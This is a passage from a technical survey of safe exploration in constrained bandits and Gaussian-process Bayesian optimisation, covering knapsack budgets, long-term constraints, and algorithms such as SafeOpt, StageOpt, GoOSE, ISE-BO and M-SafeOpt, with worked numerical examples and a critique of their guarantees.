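In the example, rescaling makes each round use half a unit of time. Suppose for simplicity that the learner knows all the means. At equal prices, the default earns 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 per unit of expense and the alternative earns 0.9/1.3 = 0.69, so the learner plays the default. This uses up the time budget faster than the cost budget, so the price of time rises relative to the price of cost. After nine default plays, the alternative earns more per unit of expense. Playing the alternative raises the price of cost faster than the price of time, which makes the default better again. From then on, the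 learner alternates between the two.

PrimalDualBwK estimates each arm's consumption by its lower confidence bound, whereas a safe learner under a per-round limit would use the upper one. The budget still holds with certainty, to within one round's consumption, because the learner tracks how much it has actually consumed. A variant that plays only arms certain to fit within the remaining budget avoids even that overshoot. But learning how much each arm consumes uses up some of the budget, starting with one play of every arm.

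If OPT is the expected reward of the best policy, regret is at most of order

√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B),

up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves a lower bound of the same form. In the example, the two terms are about 37 and 44. With the theorem's logarithmic factors, and its unspecified constants set to 1, the bound is about 330, nearly half of the best possible reward. If the number of rounds and the budget were both 100 times larger, regret would be only about ten times larger, apart from the logarithms.

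### Two actions under five limits

The table shows the best plan for the same two actions under each kind of limit, assuming that costs don't vary and that the learner knows each action's mean.

| Limit | Best plan for 1,000 rounds | Reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each action at most 0.5 | Default always | 500 | 200 |
| Expected cost of each round's policy at most 0.5 | Either action with equal probability | about 700 | about 500 |
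| Total cost at most 500 | 500 plays of each, in any order | 700 | 500 |
| Total cost after t rounds at most 0.5t, for every t | 500 plays of each, never ahead of the permitted rate | 700 | 500 |
| Floor on total reward only | Alternative always | 900 | 800 |

The reward floor does nothing to limit cost here, and each play of the alternative even adds to the conservative budget.

The three plans that earn 700 differ only in when the costly plays occur. Under a total budget, all 500 costly plays can come first. The learner has then incurred a cost of 400 by the halfway point, compared with 250 at an even rate. If the experiment ends there, its average cost is 0.8 per play. A policy-level limit spreads the costly plays at random over the whole run.

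Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, study the limit in the fourth row. This limit prevents early overspending, but the learner can still save up by playing the default 500 times and then play the alternative 500 times in a row. Their algorithm, SUAK, aims for slightly less than the permitted rate to build up slack, and skips a round if the next cost might break the limit. In their simulations, it earned considerably more than standard knapsack methods with an added safety check, which stayed close to the limit and skipped more rounds. Its regret bound grows only like K log T for K arms, but depends heavily on the gaps between arms. In the example, the bound's leading term, with a constant of 1, is about 3,700, more than five times what a perfect learner could earn.

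### Constraints that hold only in the long run

Under a long-term constraint, the learner has no stopping rule and plays all T rounds. Its total violation, the sum of (cost − τ) over the rounds, must grow more slowly than T. *Online LLM Selection via Constrained Bandits with Time-Varying Demand* (2026), for example, requires only that the average shortfall against its constraints tend to zero. A total violation of √T would meet this standard. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, which with τ = 0.5 allows 333 plays of the alternative even if no rounds with cost below τ offset them.

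Rounds below the limit count as negative violations and cancel positive ones. If the learner plays the default and the alternative equally often, its total violation is zero, although half its actions exceed the limit by 0.3. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) therefore also bounds the sum of the positive violations alone, so that a learner can't make up for early harm by playing very safely later. In this example, the sum is 150 if the learner plays each action 500 times without randomising. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) uses the same kind of measure.

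However, both papers apply the measure to a policy's expected cost. A learner may therefore choose between the two actions by a fair coin toss in every round without any violation, as it may under OPLB's limit. Under this measure, a low-cost round cannot offset a high-cost one, but a low-cost action can still offset a high-cost action within a single policy.

An intermediate option is to bound the total violation separately over chosen subsequences of rounds, as *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) does for agents that act on shared forecasts. If each hospital ward had its own subsequence, results below the limit in one ward could not offset results above it in another, although they could still offset those of other patients in the same ward.

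### When the violation reaches zero

To get back under a long-term limit after breaking it, the learner must use less than the limit allows. Slater's condition guarantees that this is possible by requiring some policy to satisfy the constraint with a margin s > 0. In the example, the default has s = 0.3, so each play of the default cancels one play of the alternative. The condition is weaker than having a known safe action, because the learner need not know which policy has the margin.

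Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, use this condition to bring the expected total violation down to zero. With a single constraint, their algorithm keeps a debt Q, which starts at zero, and in round t plays the action with the highest value of

r̂(a) − Q·(c(a) − τ)/Vₜ, where Vₜ = s√(2t/3).

Here r̂(a) is an optimistic estimate of reward, and Q/Vₜ is the weight on cost. After each play, the algorithm adds cₜ − τ + √(6/t) to Q, or sets Q to zero if the result is negative. The √(6/t) term is pessimistic because it makes the learner offset more than its actual excess cost. In the main version, the learner sees the cost of every action before choosing, which makes the problem much easier than the problems in the previous two sections.

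After t rounds, the expected total violation is at most

max{0, (48/s)·log(16/s) + 24/s² + 30/s + 8 − √t}.

This bound reaches zero after a number of rounds that does not depend on T but can be very large. With s = 0.3, the bound is about 1,011 − √t, which reaches zero after about a million rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the theorem still allows a violation of 979. A learner that always played the alternative would have a violation of only 300, so the theorem places no restriction on a run of that length.

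The algorithm itself is much more cautious than this. If it were given the rewards in the example, it would play the alternative once and then the default until about round 230, when the debt from the extra terms would be gone. Its total violation would already be back to zero after round two.

Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that the constraint holds with probability one after a constant number of rounds, but the theorem bounds an expectation. A separate result covers the costs that actually occur, whose total exceeds the limit with probability of order exp(−s√t/50) for large enough t. With s = 0.3, the exponential is still 0.55 after 10,000 rounds and falls to 0.0025 after a million.

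Liu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on hospital data, assigning patients to wards under limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In a representative run, the three violations fell to zero after 32, 50 and 54 rounds. The experiment set Vₜ and the extra term differently from the theorem, so it supports the method more than the bound. They also give a version of the algorithm for when the learner sees costs only after acting, which assumes that costs are linear in known features. The time until its violation reaches zero grows with log²T.

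### Budgets that refill

In some problems, the learner can restore a budget. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shopkeeper who each day either opens the shop or goes to the supplier for more stock. The paper's method also puts prices on resources. If any budget falls below 1, the most that a round can consume, the method plays a "void" action that restores resources.

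If rewards and consumption come from fixed distributions, regret is of order √T. If an adversary chooses them, the method still earns a fraction (ρ + β)/(1 + β) of what the best fixed action would earn without constraints, up to an error that grows more slowly than T. Here ρ = B/T, and β is the least that the void action restores to the budget. With ρ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.5 if nothing is restored and 0.58 if β = 0.2.

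For fixed distributions, Bernasconi and colleagues assume only that the void action restores resources on average, so an unlucky round could consume some of a nearly empty budget. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi, 2026) rules this out by assuming that the void action restores at least β of every resource every time it is played. The learner in that paper also sees all rewards and consumption before it acts. Its regret is of order √T/(ρ + β), compared with √T/ρ without replenishment.

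They also identify cancellation between resources. Suppose two resources both have a price of 1 and a permitted rate of 0.5 per round. An action that uses 0.9 of the first and restores 0.9 of the second incurs a penalty of 0.4 and a credit of 1.4. The net credit of 1 makes the action look attractive even though it quickly uses up the first resource. Chiefari and colleagues' algorithm keeps the prices within bounds despite such credits and checks each budget separately before acting.

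### Which harms can share a total

A total budget suits resources that can be saved on one action and spent on another, such as money, battery charge or stock. A company that overspends on advertising on Monday can make up for it by spending less on Tuesday. A total is also necessary when harm builds up, as with one worker's exposure to radiation. A limit of 0.5 on each action would permit 1,000 exposures of 0.4, which add up to 400, even if a total of 300 were lethal.

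A total budget is unsuitable when each round affects a different person, or when one bad round does damage that later rounds can't repair. Elumar and colleagues suggest applying their running limit to clinical trials, with side effects counted against the limit, but skipping one participant would then allow the next to suffer worse side effects.

Counting deaths against a very small budget doesn't solve this. Someone would have to die before the learner found out that a treatment is lethal, and PrimalDualBwK begins by trying every treatment. The second term of its regret bound is also larger than OPT whenever the budget is smaller than the number of treatments, so the theorem would not guarantee any useful learning.

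Preventing harms of this kind requires a limit on each action and enough prior knowledge to certify an action as safe before anyone tries it. The same trial may also need a total budget for its drug supply. A knapsack algorithm that chooses only from the certified safe set could apply both constraints, but the regret bounds above would not automatically apply, because that set changes as the learner gathers data.

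## How do Gaussian-process methods enlarge a set of safe actions?

The linear methods assume that cost is a linear function of known features, but often it isn't. For example, a robot may perform better as its controller becomes more aggressive, then much worse once it starts to oscillate. Gaussian-process methods instead assume that the unknown function is smooth, in a sense the analyst specifies in advance, so measuring one setting gives evidence about similar ones.

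In the standard problem, the learner picks a setting x, observes f(x) plus noise, and must keep f(x) at or above a threshold h in every round. A limit τ on cost has the same form if f is minus the cost and h is −τ.

### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The analyst usually sets the prior mean to zero and chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

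k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2l²),

where the length scale l controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. With l = 1, the correlation is 0.88 between inputs 0.5 apart and 0.14 between inputs 2 apart.

Suppose the learner has observed values y = (y₁, …, yₜ) at inputs x₁, …, xₜ, with noise variance λ. Let K now be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of these inputs, and k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and each of them. The posterior mean and variance at x are

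μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations, and the variance is smallest near the sampled inputs. For example, if the learner observes the value 1 at x = 0, with l = 1 and λ = 0.01, it estimates f(0.5) as 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.48. It estimates f(2) as 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is almost as large as it was before the observation.

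The formula for σ² does not include the observed values y. A surprising result therefore changes the estimate but does not make the learner less certain, so σ cannot be used to detect a badly wrong kernel.

### Why a credible interval is not enough

A safety certificate needs a multiplier β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x and in every round.

Setting β = 1.96 gives the usual 95% credible interval, but this covers only one input in one round. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) corrects for this when there are finitely many inputs, using β = √(2 log(nt²π²/6δ)) for n inputs in round t. With 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, β is about 5.6 by round 50.

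The corrected interval's probability is still an average over functions drawn from the prior. If a factory tuned many machines whose response functions followed the prior, the bounds would fail for at most 5% of them. But for a particular machine with an unusual response, the bounds might fail almost every time someone tuned it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* points out that a safe learner faces one fixed function and that only the data are random.

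Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove a bound without assuming that f was drawn from a Gaussian process. They use the Gaussian process only to design the algorithm, and instead assume a limit on how complex f can be.

### The RKHS norm

Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. It contains all weighted sums of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, zᵢ), together with their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is

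‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩, the norm of the function f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩ is the length of θ. A known bound ‖f‖ ≤ B therefore corresponds to the bound S on the length of the unknown parameter θ in linear bandits.

For a squared-exponential kernel, a function with a small norm changes slowly relative to the length scale. An inequality in Chowdhury and Gopalan's paper implies that

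|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·|x − x′| / l.

For this kernel, a norm bound B also gives a Lipschitz constant. If B = 2 and l = 0.5, f can change by at most 4 per unit of distance.

To see why β has to depend on B, suppose the learner has measured f exactly at 0 and 1, and l = 1. The posterior standard deviation at 0.5 is about 0.17. A function with norm at most 2 can differ from the posterior mean there by at most 0.35, but one with norm 10 can fall below the mean by up to 1.7. Both functions can fit the two measurements exactly, so the learner can't tell from the data which limit applies. In general, even if the noise happened to be zero in every observation, the posterior mean could be wrong by up to Bσ(x).

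Chowdhury and Gopalan add a second term for noise. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R, their multiplier in round t is

β = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where γ is the maximum information gain, explained below. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the analyst has to set λ to at least 1 for this formula to hold.

The learner's choices depend on past data, so the proof for the noise term uses a self-normalised concentration inequality. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) describes this inequality as controlling the growth of a random process after rescaling it by its own variance. Later work has changed the noise term, but a confidence radius in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) still includes B.

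With finitely many actions, many common kernels give every function a finite norm, but the learner still needs a specific number to use as B.

### Maximum information gain

The information gain from t observations measures how much they reduce uncertainty about f. For a Gaussian process, it equals ½ log det(I + K/λ), and γₜ is its maximum over all choices of t inputs.

With λ = 1, measuring the same point ten times gives an information gain of 1.2, while measuring ten points far enough apart to have uncorrelated values gives 3.5. If the kernel makes all the inputs highly correlated, new measurements soon add little information, and γₜ grows slowly. γₜ therefore acts as an effective number of unknown parameters, like the dimension d in a linear bandit. Srinivas and colleagues show that γₜ grows at most like (log t)ᵈ⁺¹ for the squared-exponential kernel with d-dimensional inputs. For Matérn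 kernels, which allow rougher functions, their bound grows like a power of t with exponent below 1, up to a logarithmic factor.

Computing γ exactly is NP-hard. Repeatedly choosing the most uncertain point achieves at least 63% of it, which is enough to give an upper bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* instead recommends a multiplier based on the points the learner has actually sampled:

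β = B + (R/√λ)·√(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)).

These improvements matter because the first bound for a fixed function, by Srinivas and colleagues, was very loose. It used β = √(2B² + 300γ log³(t/δ)). With B = 2, γ = 5, δ = 0.01 and noise of at most 1, β is about 1,080 in round 100, compared with 6.6 in Chowdhury and Gopalan's version.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use these bounds in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches a finite set of actions for one with high reward, and f is both the reward and the quantity that must stay above h. The user supplies the kernel, B, a Lipschitz constant L, and an initial set S₀ of actions known to be safe. In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

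1. **Update the bounds.** It computes μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every action and intersects this interval with all the earlier ones. The ends of the result are the lower bound ℓ(x) and upper bound u(x). Actions in S₀ start with a lower bound of h.
2. **Certify new actions.** It adds x′ to the certified safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
3. **Find possible maximisers.** These are the certified actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set.
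4. **Find possible expanders.** These are the certified actions that would certify at least one new action if their true value equalled their upper bound, so that u(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some uncertified x′.
5. **Choose.** From the maximisers and expanders together, it plays the action with the widest interval, u(x) − ℓ(x).

Suppose the safety threshold h is 0, the Lipschitz constant L is 1, and three certified actions have confidence intervals [0.6, 0.8], [0.1, 0.7] and [0.2, 0.3]. The first two are possible maximisers because their upper bounds are at least 0.6, the highest lower bound. The third cannot be the best, but it is a possible expander if an uncertified action lies within 0.3 of it. Among the possible maximisers and expanders, SafeOpt plays the action with the widest interval, which here is the second. It does not play actions that could neither be the best nor expand the certified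 set, however uncertain their values are.

SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so the lower bounds never fall and the certified set never shrinks. This simplifies the proof, but it also means that an action certified because of a wrong early interval stays certified, even if later data contradict that interval.

### Why every choice is safe

With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds hold for every action in every round. If they hold, we can prove by induction on the rounds that all certified actions are safe.

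In round 0, every action in S₀ is safe by assumption. Now suppose that every action in the previous certified set Sₜ₋₁ is safe, and take any x′ in Sₜ. By step 2, there is an x in Sₜ₋₁ with ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the second holds because ℓ(x) is a correct lower bound, and the third is the certification rule. So x′ is safe. Since SafeOpt plays only certified actions, the function's value never falls below h at any action it plays.

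The inequality requires only that the lower bound at x be correct, not that x be safe. The safety of S₀ matters because SafeOpt gives the actions in S₀ a lower bound of h before it has any data. If one of them is unsafe, that bound is false, and the learner may play an unsafe action in the first round.

As in linear bandits, safety doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among certified actions, so steps 3 to 5 affect only how quickly it makes progress.

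*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends the method to several safety functions, which can differ from the reward function. An action must pass the certification test for each safety function, but the evidence for each test can come from a different known action. For example, one tested motor setting might show that a new setting won't overheat the motor, and another might show that it won't cause too much vibration.

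### How far the certificates reach

Suppose settings lie along a line, the safety threshold h is 0, the Lipschitz constant L is 1, and the learner starts at x = 0. Its measurements there give a lower bound of 0.5 on f. Since f can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, every setting up to 0.5 is safe. The learner then measures at 0.5 and gets a lower bound of 0.3, which extends the certified set to 0.8. A lower bound of 0.05 at 0.8 extends the set only to 0.85.

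Suppose that f falls below zero just after 0.9, and that a second safe region with higher rewards begins beyond 1.2. Since f(0.9) = 0 and L = 1, f(x) is at most 0.9 − x for any x below 0.9. Even if the learner knows f(x) exactly, it can therefore certify settings only up to x + (0.9 − x) = 0.9, so SafeOpt never reaches the better region. Although it could try a setting such as 1.3 without playing the unsafe ones in between, it has no evidence that 1.3 is safe.

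If measurement error means the learner knows each value only to within ε, it can't certify anything beyond 0.9 − ε. With ε = 0.05, it stops at 0.85. Wide spacing between actions can also stop the safe set from growing. If the available settings were 0.1 apart, the lower bound of 0.05 at 0.8 would not certify any new setting.

Sui and colleagues define the reachable safe set to make this precise. For a set S of safe actions, let

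Reach(S) = S ∪ {x′ : f(x) − ε − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x in S}.

These are the actions that the learner could certify as safe after measuring everything in S to within ε. The reachable safe set R̄(ε) is the result of repeating this operation from S₀ until it adds no new actions. In the example, R̄(0.05) can't extend beyond 0.85. SafeOpt's benchmark is f*(ε), the highest reward in R̄(ε), which may be much lower than the highest reward among all safe actions.

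The learner could reach the second region only if someone supplied a known safe action there or if it had another form of protection. *GoSafe* (2021), for example, monitors a robot's state during each trial and switches to a safe backup policy if danger is imminent. This kind of intervention isn't possible when the learner observes only the outcome of a completed action.

### How long the search takes

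Let N be the number of actions in R̄(0), the set the learner could certify if it knew f exactly at every certified action. Let C = 8/log(1 + 1/λ), and let t* be the first round for which

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

with β and γ taken at round t*. (Sui and colleagues write β for the square of the multiplier used here.) Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

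- Every action SafeOpt plays is safe.
- From round t* on, the certified action with the highest lower bound has a reward of at least f*(ε) − ε.

The proof divides the run into stages during which the certified set does not change. Within a stage, the sets of possible maximisers and expanders can only shrink, and SafeOpt always measures the most uncertain action in them. Each measurement of an uncertain action provides information, but the total is at most γ. It follows that after m rounds of a stage, the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders is at most

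√(Cβ²γ/m).

After Cβ²γ/ε² rounds, every such interval is therefore at most ε wide. Suppose the learner could certify a new action x′ if it knew f(x) to within ε for some x in the certified set. Then f(x) − ε − L|x − x′| ≥ h. Since u(x) ≥ f(x), x is a possible expander, so its interval is at most ε wide. Its lower bound is then at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′. So either the certified set grows or it already contains all of R̄(ε).

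The set gains at least one action each time it grows and never extends beyond R̄(0), so it can grow at most N times. This is why the bound multiplies the length of a stage by N + 1. In the last stage, the best certified action is among the possible maximisers, and its lower bound is within ε of its true reward. The action with the highest lower bound is therefore at most ε worse than the best certified action.

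The resulting number of rounds can be very large. If N = 100, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and B, R and λ are all 1, then t* is about 37 million, even with Chowdhury and Gopalan's smaller β and the smallest possible γ. Measuring each of the 100 actions 1,600 times would take only 160,000 rounds and estimate every reward to within about 0.05. The theorem's bound is much larger because it allows a full stage for each action that joins the certified set, as if the learner had to start measuring again each time.

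The guarantee on the chosen action still holds if the user stops SafeOpt before t*, provided the confidence interval of every maximiser and expander is at most ε wide.

### Certifying from the model alone

Sui and colleagues write that no algorithm that learns f only to within ε could certify an action outside R̄(ε). This is true if the Lipschitz constant is the only link between actions, but a Gaussian process provides another link, which an algorithm can sometimes use to certify more distant actions.

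The paper also gives a variant that uses this information to certify x′ if its own lower bound ℓ(x′) is at least h, even when no neighbour certifies it. This is safe because f(x′) ≥ ℓ(x′) ≥ h. The set can now grow beyond R̄(0), so the convergence bound must use the total number of actions in place of N + 1.

Berkenkamp and colleagues go further and drop both the Lipschitz constant and the intersection of intervals. They argue that a kernel already encodes smoothness and is easier to specify than L. Their version is still safe with probability at least 1 − δ, because an action enters the certified set only if it is in S₀ or its current lower bound is high enough. However, they don't prove that it explores everything it could safely reach. Its safety also depends entirely on β, and thus on B. In the original version, setting L cautiously gives some protection against overestimating how far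 a certificate extends.

### The first experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other rules. GP-UCB plays the action with the highest upper bound and ignores safety, while Safe-UCB plays the certified action with the highest upper bound. In the first test, they drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid and ran each algorithm for 100 rounds from 100 different safe starting points per function. SafeOpt found better actions than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-reward actions at the edge of the certified set, which it had to measure to expand the set. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB rarely fell below the threshold, while GP-UCB often did.

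A second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with the mean rating as the safety threshold. For one user, GP-UCB recommended a film below the threshold on its fourth attempt, while the first four recommendations from SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were all above it. Over 300 rounds, these two algorithms very rarely made unsafe recommendations. In a third test, the actions were electrode configurations for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats, and the reward was the resulting muscle activity. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

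The test conditions favoured SafeOpt. The random functions came from the same kind of process that the algorithm assumed, and Sui and colleagues estimated L from other functions drawn from that process. For the rat experiments, they fitted the kernel to data from 351 stimulations, which a clinician would not have before treating a first patient. They do not report exactly how they set β. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* infers that they used a heuristic value. If so, the experiments show that the search procedure can work but do not test the theorem's safety guarantee.

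## When do Gaussian-process methods find the best safe action?

SafeOpt eventually finds a nearly optimal reachable action, but it can waste measurements on uncertain actions at the edge of the certified set, even where no good action could lie beyond them. Its theorem also puts no limit on the reward lost during the search. That loss may not matter to an engineer who tunes a machine before using it, but it does matter if every trial is a patient's treatment.

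Suppose settings lie along a line, and the learner has certified those from −1 to 1 as safe. The reward is known to be at least 0.8 at 0 and at most 0.5 everywhere to the left of −1, and it might reach 0.9 just to the right of 1. Measuring at −1 could enlarge the certified set but not lead to a better action. SafeOpt still treats −1 as a possible expander and measures there whenever the confidence interval there is the widest.

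When the same function measures both reward and safety, this waste is inherent because the reward at the edge of the safe region is only slightly above the safety threshold.

### StageOpt and GoOSE

StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), splits the search into two stages. The first stage measures only possible expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one. It ends when every expander's interval is narrower than a tolerance ε or the rounds set aside for expansion run out. The second stage seeks high reward by running GP-UCB inside the certified set. In the example, StageOpt would begin by measuring at both −1 and 1, so it also wastes trials on the left edge.

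Because its stages are separate, StageOpt also doesn't need to compare uncertainty about reward with uncertainty about safety, which SafeOpt has to do. That comparison makes little sense if one is measured as a gripping force and the other as a temperature. StageOpt's first stage can measure safety alone, for example by asking a patient only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and its second stage can use any standard optimiser, including one for dueling bandits. The paper proves finite-time bounds for both stages. In a clinical test of spinal cord stimulation, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy.

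*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses the wasted trials with a method called GoOSE. Any optimiser that ignores safety can propose a target from the actions that might still turn out to be safe. If the target is certified, GoOSE plays it. Otherwise, GoOSE measures certified actions that could help to certify the target, until the target is either certified or ruled out. In the example, GP-UCB would propose a target to the right of 1, so GoOSE would never measure at −1 just to expand the certified set.

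*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) gives a one-step version of the rule for discarding targets. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 1, ε is 0.05, and the safety value at setting 1 lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The lower bound certifies settings up to 1.1, and the upper bound keeps settings up to 1.25 as possible targets. If the target is 1.2, GoOSE measures at 1. It can play the target once the lower bound reaches 0.2. If the upper bound falls below 0.25 first, and no other certified action could show that the target is safe, GoOSE drops it and requests another.

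Turchetta and colleagues report that GoOSE needed far less data than earlier methods in their experiments. In the worst case it needs no less, because an optimiser that proposes targets in every direction will make GoOSE explore everything. Such proposals are likely early in a run, when the reward could still be high almost anywhere. Turchetta and colleagues also derive a bound on a form of cumulative regret when the optimiser has low regret. But GoOSE may have to measure settings with very low rewards to certify that a promising target is safe.

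### Measuring information about safety

The width of an action's confidence interval is only an indirect guide to what a measurement there would reveal about other actions. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, calculate this information from the Gaussian process itself. Their method, ISE-BO, needs no Lipschitz constant. Their 2024 preprint of the same title gives the rule: among the certified actions x, choose the one that maximises

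max{ max over z of I(x; whether z is safe), I(x; f*) }.

Here I(x; ·) is the expected reduction in entropy from measuring at x, z can be any action, certified or not, and f* is the best safe reward. The first term favours measurements that would show whether another action is safe, and the second favours measurements that would reveal the best safe reward.

Suppose z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the entropy of its safety is log 2, or 0.69. The learner can measure at one of two certified actions, both with a posterior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. Under the preprint's closed-form approximation, measuring at the first action, whose safety value has a correlation of 0.9 with that of z, reduces the expected entropy to 0.37, while measuring at the second, with a correlation of 0.3, reduces it only to 0.67. A rule based on interval width would rank the two actions equally.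 It also would not account for noise in the next measurement, although raising the noise variance at the first action to 1 would increase the expected entropy after measurement from 0.37 to 0.54.

The safety term does not depend on reward, so ISE-BO may still measure at −1 in the opening example. It does so only when measuring there would give more information about safety than measuring anywhere else would give about safety or the best reward. This comparison works best when reward and safety have similar scales, a restriction that StageOpt avoids.

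Like SafeOpt, ISE-BO plays only safe actions with probability at least 1 − δ. Bottero and colleagues also prove that, when the set of actions is finite and the reward term is approximated, the method eventually certifies the best reachable action as safe and learns its reward to any desired accuracy. An action is reachable if every accurate enough Gaussian-process model would certify it, step by step from the initial safe action.

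If the estimated safety values can be as large as 1, the proof of this guarantee needs more than 10²⁰ rounds to bring the standard deviation down to 0.1 everywhere in the certified set. The safety term gives the learner almost no reason to measure a clearly safe action more precisely, because another measurement would add almost no information about whether the action is safe.

ISE-BO and SafeOpt did about equally well on 50 pairs of random two-dimensional functions, with similar rates of safety violations. They also did about equally well at tuning a simulated pendulum controller. ISE-BO had an advantage on a function that stays just above the safety threshold over a long stretch. SafeOpt crossed that stretch efficiently only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant. ISE-BO also did better in four and six dimensions when one half of the space was noisier than the other. SafeOpt-style rules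 sampled both halves about equally often and stayed closer to the starting point. The experiments therefore support ISE-BO mainly when noise is uneven or a good Lipschitz constant is unknown.

### Why low regret is harder than convergence

In the linear methods, the learner can test the safety of a distant action by moving part of the way towards it, which also earns part of the extra reward. A Gaussian-process learner may have to try settings along the way that earn much less than those already known.

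Suppose the learner can reach a new region only through a setting where the safety function is 0.01 above the threshold and the reward is 0.5 below the best known reward. If safety measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the learner needs about 10,000 of them there just to reduce the standard error to 0.01. With a margin of 0.001, it would need a million. Even the 10,000 measurements give up 5,000 in reward, with nothing gained if the new region is poor. But if the learner skips the measurements and the region is good, it loses reward in every later round.

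SafeOpt's theorem compares the learner only with actions it can reach using measurements accurate to within ε. A bound on regret relative to the best safe action overall needs some assumption that rules out cases where reaching that action requires more accurate measurements.

### A safety function that rises in one variable

*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) assumes that each action has the form (s, x), where s is a number between 0 and 1 and x contains the other settings. The safety function g(s, x) must stay at or below τ. It increases with s for every x, and s = 0 is always safe. For example, s might be the torque applied to a pendulum and x its starting angle. The reward f(s, x) need not increase with s.

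This removes the narrow passages between values of x. The learner can start at s = 0 for any x and raise s from there, so it can reach every region, and regret can be measured against the best safe action overall.

The learner also knows two rates, L_f and L_g. When s increases by one unit, reward rises by at most L_f and cost by at least L_g. In each round, the algorithm, M-SafeOpt, does the following:

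1. For each remaining x, it finds the highest s whose upper confidence bound on cost is at most τ.
2. It uses the lower bound on cost at that point and the rate L_g to calculate the highest s that could still be safe. It then uses L_f to bound the reward available there.
3. It discards x if neither the certified values of s nor the possible extension could beat the best lower bound on reward found anywhere.
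4. For each x that remains, it considers the certified s with the highest upper bound on reward. It also considers the edge of the certified range if going further could beat the best lower bound on reward.
5. It plays the most uncertain of these candidates, counting uncertainty about reward for all of them and uncertainty about cost only at the edges.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the certified range for some x ends at s = 0.4, where the cost lies between 0.3 and 0.5. If L_g is 0.5, the true limit is at most 0.4 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.8. If reward at the edge is at most 0.6 and L_f is also 0.5, reward at the true limit is at most 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Further expansion at this x is then pointless if an action elsewhere earns at least 0.85, and SafeOpt has no comparable test for ruling it out.

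The same calculation underlies the regret bound. Let w be the half-width of the cost interval at the edge of the certified range for the best x. If the best action is not yet certified, the upper bound at the edge is at least τ and the true cost is at least τ − 2w. The best safe s is then at most 2w/L_g further on, and its reward is at most 2wL_f/L_g higher. The edge is one of the candidates, and M-SafeOpt plays the most uncertain candidate, so w is no larger than the uncertainty at the action it plays. The regret in any round is at most 8 + 6L_f/L_g times that uncertainty. Total regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

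(1 + L_f/L_g)·(β_g√(Tγ_g) + β_f√(Tγ_f)),

where β and γ are the confidence multiplier and maximum information gain for cost and reward. For a squared-exponential kernel, this grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

Losalka and Scarlett argue that some assumption like the two rates is unavoidable. If the cost could level off just below τ, the learner would need an enormous number of measurements to find where it crosses τ, as in the narrow passage example. M-SafeOpt certifies actions without using the rates, so wrong values for them don't make it unsafe, but they may lead it to discard the best x. Wrongly assuming that cost increases with s is more dangerous, because M-SafeOpt treats every s below the certified limit as safe without checking it separately.

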